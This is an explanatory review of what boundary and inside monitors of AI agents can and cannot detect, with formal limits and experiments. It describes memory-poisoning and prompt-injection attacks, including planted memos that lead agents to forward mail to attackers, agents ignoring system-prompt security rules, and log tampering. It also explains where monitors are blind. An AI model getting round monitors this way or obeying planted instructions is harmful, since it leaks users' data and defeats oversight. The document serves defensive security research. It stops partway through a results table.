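# What monitoring from outside an AI agent cannot detect

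## What can be seen at an agent's boundary, and what only inside it?

An AI agent is a language model together with the software that gives it tools, a memory and a task loop. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses the programmer Simon Willison's shorter definition, that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". Agents write software, answer mail and fill in spreadsheets, usually with the access rights of the person they work for. Because they make mistakes and attackers can steer them, many organisations run monitors, which are programs, sometimes language models themselves, that read a record of the agent's activity and raise an alarm when something looks wrong.

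A boundary monitor reads only what crosses the agent's boundary: inputs, outputs, tool calls, network traffic and system events. An inside monitor reads the agent's internal state, which includes its memory, the text assembled for the model, messages between sub-agents, the model's reasoning text and the numbers inside the model. Some researchers argue that boundary monitors must miss certain attacks because the information that identifies them as attacks never reaches the boundary. Judging this argument requires knowing what crosses the boundary and what stays inside, which an ordinary office task can show.

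### One task through the agent

A user might ask an office assistant to send out the monthly report. The assistant reads the user's mail, keeps notes between sessions and is allowed to send mail. Pirch and colleagues trace the path of such a request through agents modelled on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on its user's own machine.

The request arrives as an event at a gateway, the component that filters who may talk to the agent. A timer or an incoming message can be an event too, so the assistant may start work with nobody at the keyboard. The event then passes to the harness, the software around the model that assembles its context, stores its memory and carries out its tool calls. The harness builds a system prompt, which Pirch and colleagues write as

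p = f(I, Mₑ, T, S, Cₑ)

where I is the agent's identity (its name, manner and standing instructions), Mₑ the part of long-term memory that the harness retrieves for event e, T the set of tools, S the descriptions of installed skills (written guidance for particular kinds of task) and Cₑ the context of the session. The request e itself goes in as the user prompt. Of these six ingredients only e has just crossed the agent's edge. The names of the people who get the report may well sit in Mₑ, in a note.

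The model then turns the text into long lists of numbers, called activations, transforms them layer by layer using the weights it acquired in training, and produces new text. Many models write out some reasoning first. The model then gives either an answer or a tool call, which is a structured request such as "send mail" with a recipient, a subject and an attachment. The harness parses the call, runs the tool, appends the result to the list of messages and calls the model again, until the model signals that it has finished or the harness reaches its step limit. The user then gets a reply through the gateway. Depending on the gateway, the channel and the settings, that reply may leave out most of the message list, including tool results and intermediate reasoning.

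Finally, the agent may update its memory. All four agents that Pirch and colleagues examined keep memory in text files, separate lasting lessons from daily notes, and compact their memory when the user asks or when the context nears its size limit. What remains is part of the agent's persistent state, which consists of the memory, instructions, skills and settings it keeps between sessions. Session history and tool outputs are shorter-lived, but a memory update can move their content into the persistent state. A sentence from a stranger's email can therefore appear, reworded, in Mₑ several weeks later.

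### Four observation points

A monitor can tap this path at four places.

| Observation point | What it records | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Network and tool gateway | Requests and replies, tool calls with their arguments, the hosts at the other end | The notes and other context that led to a call |
| Operating system | Programs started, files opened or changed, hosts contacted, including by scripts | The purpose of an event and the influence of a file's text on the model |
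| Harness | Assembled context, memory reads and writes, tool calls and results, any reasoning text that the model's provider returns | What a script does once it is running; the model's computation |
| Model | Full reasoning text, activations, weights | What the tools did in the world; where each piece of the context came from |

The gateway is the natural place for a company to monitor an agent, since the outgoing message has to pass through it. A gateway in front of the mail server receives the recipient, the text and the attachment. But it covers only the calls that go through it. Security designs used to assume that agents reach nearly all their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, but Pirch and colleagues observe that newer agents increasingly call tools directly.

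Operating-system records close that gap. Suppose the assistant runs a helper script that reads the user's private keys and uploads them. Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentSpy* that the agent's own log then contains one command, and none of the files or hosts that the script touched. A trace of system events contains them all, but it doesn't show what the events were for. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) write in *AgentSight* that an agent writing a data analysis script looks the same to a system-level monitor as a compromised agent writing a malicious one. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) describes the missing part as "decision lineage": what the agent observed, the action it proposed, the policy decision, the tool that ran and the result. In the office assistant's case, the trace would show that the harness opened the notes file that morning, just as it would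 on every other morning.

Most of that lineage exists in the harness, at least in principle. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of harness design, lists the typical contents of a harness log as every model invocation, tool call, memory read or write and decision branch, with links from each action to its causes. Actual logs may be much thinner. OpenTelemetry, an open project that sets common formats for software monitoring, covers calls to language models in its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*. Instrumentation that follows this convention should by default leave out the instructions, inputs and outputs, because they are sensitive and often large. Tool arguments and results are also opt-in. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* treats message content the same way for whole agent runs. A default record of the assistant's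 morning would therefore include the model's name, the token counts and the fact that a mail tool ran, but not the recipient. With that record, a monitor at the harness would have less information about the message than one at the mail gateway.

This is partly a trade-off. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that finer logs improve detection but take more storage and computation and expose more private data. In systems with several agents, the record is also split up. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes a system in which five agents each write their own log, so an engineer who wants to follow one request has to join the logs of all the agents it reached.

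The most detailed view is at the model itself, but most users of commercial models don't have access to it. A company that builds its assistant on Anthropic's Claude never gets the raw reasoning text. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a page of its developer documentation, the harness receives either a summary written by a different model or an empty field, which is the default on Claude Opus 5.5 and many other models. The harness gets the full reasoning only as an encrypted copy, which it sends back unchanged on the next call. Similarly, OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* states that, for safety, users of o3 and o4-mini get reasoning tokens only in summarised form. With open-weight models, whose weights anybody can download, the operator can keep everything, and OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how developers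 should pass on the raw reasoning text of its own open-weight models. "Reasoning text" in a harness log can therefore mean the model's actual words, another model's summary of them, or nothing.

Even complete access to the model does not show where each part of its context came from, unless the harness attaches labels. The model receives its context as a single run of text, and Pirch and colleagues found that all four of their agents feed trusted and untrusted data into the same context. Without labels, a note the user dictated and a note a stranger slipped in reach the model in the same form.

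### Placement and view

Authors often call a monitor "external" without specifying whether they mean its placement (where it runs) or its view (which part of what happens it receives). A monitor's placement need not determine its view.

AgentSight runs as a separate program, outside the agent's code. It uses eBPF, a Linux facility for attaching small, checked programs to points in running software. Some of its probes are attached to system events, such as the start of a program or the opening of a file. Others are attached to the functions that encrypt and decrypt the agent's traffic with its model, at the point where the text is still readable. Zheng and colleagues call the method "boundary tracing", which is a fair description of where the probes are placed. But the prompts they capture contain the assembled context, including any notes the harness retrieved, so AgentSight provides a largely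 inside view. AgentSpy also observes the agent "from outside", in the words of Bühler and colleagues, but it isn't built to read the prompts, and its summary of a run consists of commands, files and hosts.

In what follows, "outside" and "boundary" describe what a monitor sees, not where it runs. When the assistant's model runs in a provider's data centre, every prompt crosses the internet but stays within the agent, because the harness and the model are both parts of the agent. A company proxy that decrypts this traffic is therefore an inside monitor, even though it is network equipment. A plug-in that runs within the harness but receives only outgoing tool calls is a boundary monitor.

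A monitor's placement also affects whether the agent can tamper with the record. Most of today's agents write a simple log file, which a malicious skill or tool can overwrite. Pirch and colleagues were able to alter the log in three of the four agents they tested, including OpenClaw. They propose letting only the runtime write the log, in append-only or tamper-evident storage. This makes the record more trustworthy but adds no information to it. The argument that boundary monitors must miss certain attacks is based on what those monitors can observe, so moving the monitor somewhere safer does not answer it, though giving the monitor more data might.

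### Attacks and error rates

In prompt injection, an attacker gets text into a model's input so that the model follows the attacker's instructions instead of those of its user or developer. The attacker may control part of the user's input (direct injection) or plant the text in a web page, document or email that the agent will read (indirect injection). Kim and colleagues cite EchoLeak, in which a malicious document in a company email led an AI assistant to send sensitive data to an attacker's server without any action by the user.

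Memory poisoning means planting false facts or instructions in an agent's memory, where they can affect later sessions. Kim and colleagues class it among attacks by someone with access to the agent's internals. This classification may be too narrow, since an outsider can inject data by email, and Pirch and colleagues warn that compaction can make injected data permanent. In their tests, a malicious skill could also write directly to the memory of three of the four agents; the test did not apply to the fourth.

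A backdoor is behaviour that has been planted in a model's weights and appears only in response to a chosen trigger. The notes and the harness may therefore contain no sign of it.

A monitor's true positive rate is the share of harmful cases it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. Neither rate means much alone, because harmful cases are usually rare. Suppose the assistant sends 10,000 messages a year and 10 of them are harmful. A monitor with a true positive rate of 90 per cent and a false positive rate of 1 per cent would flag 9 of the harmful messages and about 100 harmless ones, so more than nine in ten alarms would be false. Kim and colleagues attribute the false alarms of input filters more to unclear boundaries between secure and insecure data than to limited accuracy.

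### The same message, requested or planted

Suppose the assistant emails the monthly report to an address outside the company. In the requested case, the user asked for this, perhaps because an auditor needs the figures. In the planted case, nobody at the company asked for it, but weeks earlier an email from a stranger led the assistant to save a note that the report also goes to that address. Because of that note, the assistant now sends an email with the same recipient, text and attachment as in the requested case.

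A monitor that receives only outgoing mail gets identical data in the two cases. One that also reads the user's chat may find a difference, since the request appears there in only one case. The cases are harder to tell apart if the user types the same sentence both times, "send out the monthly report", and the assistant takes the recipients from its notes. In the requested case, the user dictated the address some weeks earlier, and in the planted case, it came from the stranger's mail. The gateway traffic that morning is the same in both cases, as is the operating system's read of the notes file. Even the assembled context can be identical, word for word.

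The two cases differ in the note's provenance, the record of where a piece of data came from and what it passed through. A harness keeps that record only if its developers built it to, and Pirch and colleagues list provenance tracking among the things that agent memory requires. But the dictation and the stranger's mail both crossed the agent's boundary when they arrived. A boundary monitor that had kept them would have a record of both causes, but it could tell the cases apart only if something it observed connected one of them to the message sent weeks later.

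## When is an attack invisible to a monitor in principle?

Two papers argue, for different reasons, that monitoring an agent from outside must fail against certain attacks. *Agent-Native Immune System* (Shen, Chang and colleagues, 2026) discusses perimeter defences such as firewalls, intrusion detection and input filters, which try to keep threats outside a trusted boundary. It argues that these defences work for static systems but not for agents, which take in outside data, run code and change their own state. According to the paper, a perimeter defence cannot distinguish a harmless tool call from a malicious one when both pass through the same gateway, inspect the agent's reasoning for signs that somebody has hijacked its goal, or check where a retrieved memory came from. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) makes a related point about memory, arguing that monitoring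 shows that an agent took an action but not the stored episodes that motivated it.

Shen and colleagues propose to build the defence into the agent's reasoning loop, in six layers modelled on biological immunity. Their paper presents a conceptual design and reports no experiments. They acknowledge that they have not yet measured at scale how often such a defence would block harmless work, how fast it would respond, or how soon attacks would evade it. They cite attacks that other researchers have demonstrated, including memory poisoning, but a successful attack doesn't prove that every boundary monitor had to miss it.

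*The Two Boundaries* (McCann, 2026) argues that attacks can be invisible because the monitor and the agent are separate systems. The monitor's information about the agent can become inaccurate, for example if the log misses an event or the agent changes while the monitor still uses an old model of it. The monitor also receives only what the agent exposes, so it cannot detect an action that takes an unmonitored route.

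### Placement or view?

Each of these claims could depend on where the monitor runs or on what it receives. The office assistant example from the previous section helps separate these two possibilities. In that example, the assistant sends the monthly report to an outside address, either because the user asked it to or because a stranger planted a note.

Two calls can pass through the same gateway and still look different to it. A gateway that receives the recipient, the text and the attachment can tell a report sent to the finance director from one sent to a stranger. It cannot tell the requested and planted messages apart, because all three fields are the same in both. A plug-in inside the harness that received only those three fields would fail in the same way. The claim about tool calls therefore depends on what the monitor can see, and it holds only for calls whose visible contents match.

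The claim about reasoning is true almost by definition for any monitor that doesn't receive the reasoning text. But a proxy that runs on separate hardware and decrypts the traffic between the harness and the model gets the same reasoning text as a component inside the harness.

Moving the defence inside the agent helps even less with the claim about memory. Unless the harness labels its data, a component in the reasoning loop could not tell where a note came from any more than the gateway can. Both need a record of the note's origin, and a program running almost anywhere can keep one if it receives the right data.

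The design of Shen and colleagues fits this reading. One of its six layers consists of gateways, sandboxes and input filters, which are boundary defences. The inner layers have an advantage because they use traces of reasoning, memory access and tool calls, but a harness could also send those traces to a program running elsewhere.

McCann's argument is explicitly about where the monitor is placed, and part of it is sound. A separate log can lose events or fall out of date, which are real engineering problems. But a separate program with a complete and faithful copy of the harness's records would have all the information the harness has. McCann's own remedy also shows that the planted note would stay hidden even from a monitor that wasn't separate. He recommends building a single gate into the agent's execution and passing every action on the world through it. The gate checks the declared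 request, for instance whether the assistant has permission to send mail. The assistant has that permission, so the planted message would go through. McCann acknowledges that the gate enforces whatever policy it has, including a bad one.

*The Agent Knew* (Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram, 2026) shows that monitoring from inside the agent can fail for the same reason. The experiment used pairs of agent tasks that differ in a single fact, such as a policy line or the status of a ticket, which decides whether the agent may take a critical action. The two versions are identical in distribution until the agent reads that fact. The monitors included text classifiers, language models that read the agent's actions with or without its reasoning, and a classifier that read the model's activations. Before the agent had read the deciding fact, the monitors scored between 0.48 and 0.51, where 0.5 is guessing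 and 1 is perfect. Access to activations gave no advantage, because the fact had not yet reached the model. In the tasks that depended on a ticket's status, a program that looked up the ticket would have shown from the start whether the action was allowed.

### The exact condition

The argument can be made precise with three definitions. A situation is everything that bears on whether an action is harmful, which in the office example includes who wrote the note and why. The monitor's view, v, turns each situation into an observation. The monitor's rule, r, turns the observation into a verdict, "alarm" or "no alarm". Then the following holds:

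If a harmful situation h and a harmless situation b give the monitor the same observation, so that v(h) = v(b), no rule that uses only that observation can classify both correctly.

The proof is that the rule gets the same input in both situations, so it gives the same verdict in both: r(v(h)) = r(v(b)). The correct verdicts differ, so the rule is wrong in one of them.

A lemma in *Auditing Emergent LLM-Agent Collaboration through Cooperation—Obligation Coupling* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows that no monitor can be both sound and complete when two situations look the same to it and only one has the property it checks for. A sound monitor declares the property only when it holds, and a complete monitor declares it whenever it holds. The paper adds that randomness doesn't help, because a monitor that decides partly at random still has the same probability of raising an alarm in both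 situations. Perfect performance would require a probability of one in the harmful situation and zero in the harmless one.

They also measured how partial views affect the monitoring of teams of agents. Their full record contains what the agents did, what work remained and who was responsible for it, and the evidence connecting the two. In simulated tasks, a monitor that received only the agents' actions scored 0.81 out of 1 at finding claims about the work that lacked valid support, and 0 at finding badly assigned work. A monitor that received only the record of tasks and assignments scored 0 on the first and 1 on the second. The full record gave a perfect score on both, as expected, because the researchers computed the correct answers from that record.

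*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) builds a general theory of evaluation on the same fact. An observer partitions all possible inputs into cells, and two inputs share a cell if the observer cannot tell them apart. The theory's first lemma is that anything an observer computes from what it perceives, such as a verdict, a self-report or an alarm, is the same for every input in a cell. Mahran uses this to derive limits on tests for concealed abilities, on probes of a model's internal states and on what several channels can reveal together.

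Mahran gives the example of a judge who grades solutions only by their final answer. The answer is a digit from 0 to 9 and the reasoning is either valid or flawed, so there are twenty possible solutions, but the judge can sort them into only ten groups, one for each answer. A longer grading guide doesn't help if it still refers only to the final answer. A second judge who reads only the reasoning can sort the solutions into two groups, valid and flawed, and together the two judges can tell all twenty apart.

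The lemma does not determine which of the two mistakes the monitor makes. The monitor could flag every report that leaves the company, which would catch the planted message but also hold up the auditor's copy, or it could let both through. The better choice depends on how harmful a false alarm is compared with an undetected attack.

The lemma also requires a harmless situation that looks the same to the monitor. If the company never sends reports to outsiders, any report addressed to an outsider is a violation, whatever the reason for sending it, and the gateway has enough information to detect it. Zhang and colleagues state their lemma for a given class of states, and the choice of that class matters as much as the choice of view. With the same monitor, an attack that is invisible at one company may be obvious at another with stricter rules.

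The observation includes everything the monitor can use. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026), a paper on self-improving agents, notes that the corresponding statistical limit covers all the evidence supplied to a monitor, including reference records. For a gateway that archives old mail, two situations are indistinguishable only if the archives match too. In the office example they don't, because only one archive contains the stranger's email. The lemma therefore doesn't apply to that gateway, though the gateway may still miss the connection.

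### From certainty to frequencies

If harmful and harmless activity can produce the same record, no monitor can be perfect, but a very good one may still be possible. Suppose that 2 per cent of a company's legitimate reports go to a new outside address, and that all planted ones do. A report sent to such an address could be either kind, so no rule is always right. Yet a monitor that flags new outside addresses would catch every planted report and hold up only 2 per cent of the legitimate ones. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, warns against confusing the logical question of what could have produced a given record with the statistical question of how often harmful and harmless activity produce it.

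In the statistical case, Mahran's theory counts a monitor as blind if every detector built on its observations has equal true and false positive rates. This happens exactly when each cell is as frequent among harmful cases as among harmless ones. Mahran proves this for a comparison between a sender's ordinary and altered outputs, but the proof uses only the two frequency distributions, so it also applies here. If the distributions are equal, any alarm goes off equally often under both. If they differ on some set of cells, an alarm triggered by that set goes off more often under one than the other.

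Most real monitors probably fall between blindness and certainty. The usual measure of where they fall is the total variation distance, which *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) defines as follows. Let P₁ be the distribution of observations in harmful cases and P₀ the distribution in harmless ones. Then

TV(P₁, P₀) = sup |P₁(A) − P₀(A)|

where A ranges over all sets of observations and "sup" stands for the largest value, or the limit that the values approach. The distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if no observation can come from both. It limits every monitor that uses these observations:

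true positive rate − false positive rate ≤ TV(P₁, P₀)

To prove this, let A be the set of observations that trigger the alarm. The true positive rate is P₁(A) and the false positive rate is P₀(A), so their difference cannot exceed the largest difference that any set can produce. *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm* (2026) gives a proof that also covers randomised alarms, and points out that a more capable detector with the same observations faces the same limit. The limit is different for a monitor that observes more, because its observations have different distributions.

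Xu states the limit in terms of balanced accuracy, the average of the share of harmful cases a monitor blocks and the share of harmless cases it approves. Balanced accuracy is at most ½ + ½ TV, where TV is the total variation distance between the distributions of observations that harmful and harmless activity produce. A monitor reaches this maximum if it blocks whenever harmful activity is more likely than harmless activity to produce what it observes, and approves otherwise.

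The inequality is a standard result that researchers have already applied to detecting AI-written text. As models write more like people, the distance between human and machine text shrinks and every detector gets worse. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) describes the problem as an overlap between two sources. More training data can bring a detector closer to the ideal rule, but even the ideal rule makes mistakes where the sources overlap.

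### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that the distance between harmful and harmless actions at a gateway is 0.05, and the company accepts a false positive rate of 1 per cent. The monitor can then detect at most 6 per cent of attacks. If one action in 10,000 is an attack, a million actions include 100 attacks, and the monitor flags at most 6 of them. It also flags about 10,000 of the 999,900 harmless actions, so at best about 0.06 per cent of its alarms are real.

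Much of this is because attacks are rare. A monitor that caught all 100 attacks at the same false positive rate would still raise about 100 false alarms for each real one. The small distance cuts the share of alarms that are real by a further factor of about sixteen.

A monitor may fall short of this limit, depending on how a distance of 0.05 arises. One attack in twenty might leave a mark that harmless actions never leave, while the rest look normal. A monitor that flags only the mark would catch 5 per cent of attacks with no false alarms. Alternatively, an ordinary feature such as an attachment might appear in 50 per cent of harmless actions and 55 per cent of attacks. To keep its false positive rate at 1 per cent, a monitor that relies on this feature could flag only one in fifty of the actions that have it, so it would catch 1.1 per cent of attacks. Anyone who reports only the distance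 leaves out how many attacks a monitor could catch at a false positive rate the operator can accept.

### Repeated observations

These rates apply to a single action. If an attack continues over many actions, weak evidence can add up. Suppose a hijacked agent attaches a file to 55 per cent of its messages and a normal agent to 50 per cent, independently for each message. Over 1,600 messages, the normal agent sends about 800 attachments and the hijacked one about 880, with a standard deviation of about 20 in both cases. A monitor that raises an alarm above 840 would catch about 98 per cent of hijacked agents and flag about 2 per cent of normal ones.

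Xu proves that a monitor running the same request repeatedly, to find out whether the responses depend on a secret, needs a number of runs proportional to 1/ε² to detect a distance of ε with a fixed error rate. Halving the distance therefore quadruples the number of runs. A mark that only attacks leave takes fewer observations to detect. If one harmful action in twenty leaves such a mark, 45 harmful actions give the monitor a 90 per cent chance of seeing it at least once.

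If the distance is zero, none of this works. The hijacked agent would also send about 800 attachments in 1,600 messages, with the same variation, and its records would have the same distribution as the unhijacked agent's, however long they were.

Accumulating evidence also requires an attack that repeats. The office assistant sends its report once a month, so 1,600 reports would take 133 years. A security team could pool the records of many assistants, but this helps only if the same attack has affected many of them. The observations must also be independent or nearly so. Ten nearly identical messages from one script provide little more evidence than one. But actions that look normal individually may reveal an attack when viewed as a sequence. The whole sequence should then count as a single observation, and the relevant distance is between harmful and harmless sequences.

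### Three kinds of invisibility

People call an attack invisible in at least three circumstances, and the remedies are different.

In the strictest sense, an attack is invisible when the monitor's observations are the same in the harmful and harmless cases. For example, a gateway that keeps no archive cannot distinguish a requested message from a planted one. A better model or more training data cannot help, and neither can more repetitions if the observations have identical distributions in both cases. Detecting the attack requires widening the monitor's view or changing the rules so that the harmless case no longer occurs.

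In other cases the observations do differ, but no feasible test finds the difference. Xu separates the possible causes by considering the set of rules that a given monitor is able to apply. Write TV_H for the largest difference that any of those rules can exploit, and BA for the monitor's balanced accuracy. Its shortfall from perfection is then

1 − BA = (½ − ½ TV) + ½ (TV − TV_H) + (½ + ½ TV_H − BA)

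No monitor with this view can avoid the first term. The middle term arises because the monitor lacks some knowledge, and the last arises because it fails to use what it has.

Xu measured these parts in an artificial task. An assistant that serves several customers states a personal detail, and the monitor must decide whether it belongs to the customer who asked or leaked from another customer's record. When the leaked value came from the same pool as the correct one, the distance was 0, and all nine language models Xu tested performed at chance, the best possible result in that case. When the leaked value was always of the wrong type, such as a blood group given as a delivery address, the distance was 1. A 20-line program then scored 100 per cent, but the language models averaged only 60.9 per cent.

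The models had the evidence but mostly didn't use it. When Xu told them to check whether the value was the right kind for the field, their average score rose from 58.9 to 83.8 per cent, but they stayed at chance at distance 0. The models ranged from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and all were well behind the strongest models of late 2026. Xu found no sign that the more capable models did better, although a sample of nine is only large enough to reveal a strong relationship.

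In another version of the task, the leaked value was one particular member of the ordinary pool, and only the experimenter knew which. The distance was again 1, and anyone who knew the value could have been right every time, but a monitor that knew only what addresses generally look like could do no better than guess. An operator would find this hard to tell apart from true indistinguishability, because every available detector fails in both cases. By the inequality, a detector with a true positive rate of 40 per cent and a false positive rate of 10 per cent proves that the distance is at least 0.3, but no number of failed detectors proves that it is zero. A claim that an attack is invisible in principle therefore needs an argument about the view, such as a pair of matching situations.

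McCann's best-known premise, Rice's theorem of 1953, also concerns the lack of a feasible test. Under the theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property, and McCann applies this to whether a program's actions comply with a policy. The limit holds even if the monitor has the complete source code, so it applies to inside monitors too. However, the theorem is about arbitrary programs and everything they might do. Judging one finished tool call is easier, and McCann accepts that the general question may become decidable for restricted programming languages.

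An attack can also be invisible because nobody connected a monitor to the channel it uses. McCann gives the example of an agent with a filter on its outgoing mail but no check on its web browser, through which data can also leave. The lemma formally applies, because the mail filter's input is the same whether or not the browser leaks data. But a monitor on the network might record the browser's traffic, so the example is not evidence against boundary monitoring in general.

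McCann also calculates how such gaps add up. If a monitor covers 99 per cent of the routes by which an agent can act, and each action independently has a 1 per cent chance of taking an uncovered route, the chance that at least one of n actions goes unobserved is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. This is 63 per cent for 100 actions and 99.996 per cent for 1,000. The arithmetic is correct, but the assumption of independence is doubtful, because an agent that uses the same three tools all day may never take an uncovered route, or may take one constantly. The calculation also includes all unobserved actions, most of which would normally be harmless.

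It is hard to say how common such gaps are. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that AI developers do not currently disclose what fraction of their internal agents' activity they monitor, so some of those agents may lack appropriate monitoring.

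## Why do attacks through an agent's memory look like normal work?

The planted note in the office example is an attack on the assistant's persistent state. Such attacks have two stages. In the first, the agent reads something from an untrusted source, such as a stranger's email, and stores part of it. In the second, often several unrelated sessions later, somebody makes an ordinary request, and the agent retrieves the stored text and acts on it. The attacker doesn't need to be active in the second stage, and the person making the request has done nothing suspicious.

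Each of the four observation points records part of this:

| Observation point | When the agent stores the text | When the agent acts on it |
|---|---|---|
| Network and tool gateway | The arriving email or document; the save, if memory is a tool behind the gateway | The ordinary request; the outgoing message |
| Operating system | A change to a memory file by the agent's own account | A read of that file; a network connection |
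| Harness | The untrusted text in the context, then the new note | The note in the context, with its origin only if the harness labelled it |
| Model | The computation that turns the text into a note | The computation that turns the note into a tool call |

Unless the harness labelled the note with its source when the agent saved it, no observation point in the later session shows where the note came from. A monitor that covers only that session therefore can't distinguish a planted note from an identically worded one the user dictated. A monitor of the first session has more evidence because the untrusted text appears there.

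### Which defences stop a stored instruction?

*Injection-Execution Dissociation* (Leong, 2026) tested six defences against an attack through an agent's memory, using agents with simulated mail, memory and document tools. Each run had four sessions. The test software wiped the conversation between sessions but kept the memory database and the document collection, where the attacker had placed two documents. The main one, written as a compliance memorandum, required the agent to forward all outgoing email to an outside address. In the first session, the user asked the agent to look up the organisation's compliance rules and save any it found. Two sessions of unrelated work followed. In the fourth, the user asked the agent to review its stored policies and draft a project status email. In every run that Leong counted as a successful attack, the agent sent mail to the attacker's address.

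Leong chose nine open-weight models that had proved vulnerable in a screening test, then ran each one 40 times under each defence and 40 times with none. The agent stored the instruction in all 2,520 attack runs, so the results measure only whether the agent later acted on it. The last column leaves out two models whose results did not reproduce.

| Defence | What it acts on | Attack success, nine models | Attack success, seven models |
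|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 88.6% | 99.6% |
| Relevance filter | The user's request | 88.9% | 100% |
| Injection filter | The user's request | 88.9% | 100% |
| Injection filter | Retrieved documents | 88.9% | 100% |
| Small language model as judge | Retrieved documents | 88.9% | 100% |
| Security rules in the system prompt | The model's instructions | 77.8% | 100% |
| Removal of the recall tool | The path from memory to action | 11.1% | 0% |

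The two filters on the user's request failed because the malicious text arrived in a retrieved document, which they didn't check. A better filter in the same place would fail too. The two filters on retrieved documents received the text, but the injection filter didn't remove it in any of 360 runs, and the judge, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, never flagged it. The rules in the system prompt prohibited the agent from emailing addresses that the user hadn't provided in the current session, but the seven models sent such emails anyway.

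The memorandum's text contained enough information to detect the attack, although the small document filters missed it. When Leong showed it to three much stronger models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each flagged it in all 50 trials and flagged none of ten harmless compliance documents. But this memorandum openly told the agent to send mail to an outsider, so the test doesn't show how the same models would judge a message that merely gives an auditor's address.

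Removing the recall tool worked because it didn't require anyone to decide whether a note was malicious. The agent could still save notes and list their titles, but it couldn't read their contents, so the attacker's address stayed out of the outgoing message. The same restriction would have kept out an address the user had dictated. Leong measured the effect on ordinary work only in single-session tasks that needed no memory, so the effect on an assistant that relies on its notes is unknown.

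The protection also depends on memory being the only source of the instruction. Without the recall tool, some models searched the document collection again, found the memorandum and followed it. In tests on Amazon's cloud service, the attack still succeeded in 39 of 40 runs with Mistral Large 3, 22 of 40 with gpt-oss-120b and 13 of 40 with GLM-5. In another experiment, GPT-5.1 sent the mail in 74 of 99 runs without the recall tool, but in none of 285 after Leong also removed document search. Leong collected those runs before fixing a bug that corrupted the saved notes, so the exact rates are doubtful. How the agent got the instruction is clearer, because it had searched the documents in all 74 successful runs.

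A stored instruction can also go unused. GPT-5.4 kept the attacker's address in memory in all 40 runs but sent no email, because the user had asked only for a draft and had given no project news to put in it. When Leong supplied the news and asked the agent to send the email, it included the attacker in all 20 runs. Leong changed both things at once, so it's unclear which mattered. A monitor of outgoing email would have missed the stored instruction in the first 40 runs.

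Reading the memory would have been more informative. In the same follow-up with GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Haiku 4.5, the agent leaked the email in 11 of the 17 runs where its memory held a plain forwarding instruction, and in none of the 23 runs where its memory held a warning, a request for verification or no record of the address. Leong designed this comparison after seeing the earlier results, and the sample is small.

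### The same calls in the same order

A monitor that records tool calls could look for the second stage by flagging any session in which the agent reads a note and then sends mail. Leong (2026), in *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*, tested a detector based on this sequence. It receives the names, order and number of the calls but not their contents. If the attacker's address exists only in memory, and the agent can read memory only through a logged call, every successful attack must include that call before the agent sends the mail. Leong found no exception in 289 successful attacks.

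An agent that looks up a colleague's preferred address before writing to her makes the same calls in the same order as an agent attacked through its memory. In an experiment with 13 models and 4,160 sessions, a detector flagged between 24.7 and 57.6 per cent of harmless sessions, depending on how often harmless work called for memory. It flagged every harmless session in which the agent read a note before sending mail. If 1 per cent of sessions were attacks, at most 3.85 per cent of its alarms, or about one in 26, would be real.

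The same paper also reports that a classifier trained on such sequences scored 0.99, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing, at separating successful attacks from failed ones. All its examples came from sessions with a poisoned memory, so the score does not measure how well it can tell an attack from ordinary work.

The detector receives less information than a mail gateway, which also gets the recipient's address. Leong therefore tried checking recipients, which flagged all 129 legitimate emails to outside business contacts. Combining this check with the sequence still left 45 per cent flagged. A complete list of approved outside contacts would reduce these false alarms, but only at companies that can maintain one.

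The sequence disappears from the log if the harness retrieves the notes and inserts them into the context, as it does for the office assistant. In one comparison using GPT-4.1, the detector flagged 39 of 39 attacks when the agent had to call a memory tool, and 0 of 57 when the harness inserted the text. The agents weren't avoiding the memory tool in the second case, because only the harness could deliver the malicious text. Logging the harness's retrievals would close this gap, and OpenTelemetry's conventions already define entries for them. The log would then show the sequence again, both in attacks and in the harmless sessions that share it.

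The two papers have the same author and share much of their data, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

### The same account and the same files

Many agents that run on a user's own machine keep their memory, instructions and settings in ordinary files. *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (Chen, Denis and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks in which a hijacked agent alters these files itself. An operating system usually decides whether to allow a change by checking the account making it, the file affected and the kind of operation. A harmful update can match a legitimate one on all three, because the agent has permission to maintain its own files.

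Chen and colleagues write this condition as

π(a) = π(ℓ)

where a is an operation the attacker caused, ℓ is a legitimate one, and π gives the information that a particular defence receives about an operation. This is the condition for indistinguishable situations from the previous section, applied to a single file operation. They don't claim that every attack has a legitimate match, or that a program in the operating system could never inspect a file's contents.

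The experiments used a simplified agent modelled on OpenClaw, running on Linux. The first tests covered protections for the agent's main memory file against six ways of changing or deleting it. Making the file read-only stopped three of the six, or four if the administrator's account owned the file. A setting that makes a file immutable and the access-control tools AppArmor and Landlock were stronger. Each stopped all six, but they also blocked an update that the operator had approved.

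Chen and colleagues then compared detectors on 55 attack runs and 60 runs of ordinary work, which included coding, research and system administration. UNICORN and the decision tree could classify only some of the runs, so their totals are smaller.

| Detector | What it looks for | Attacks flagged | Ordinary runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | Changed files | 52 of 55 | 32 of 60 |
| Falco | Events that match preset rules | 43 of 55 | 21 of 60 |
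| STIDE | Unfamiliar sequences of system calls | 55 of 55 | 58 of 60 |
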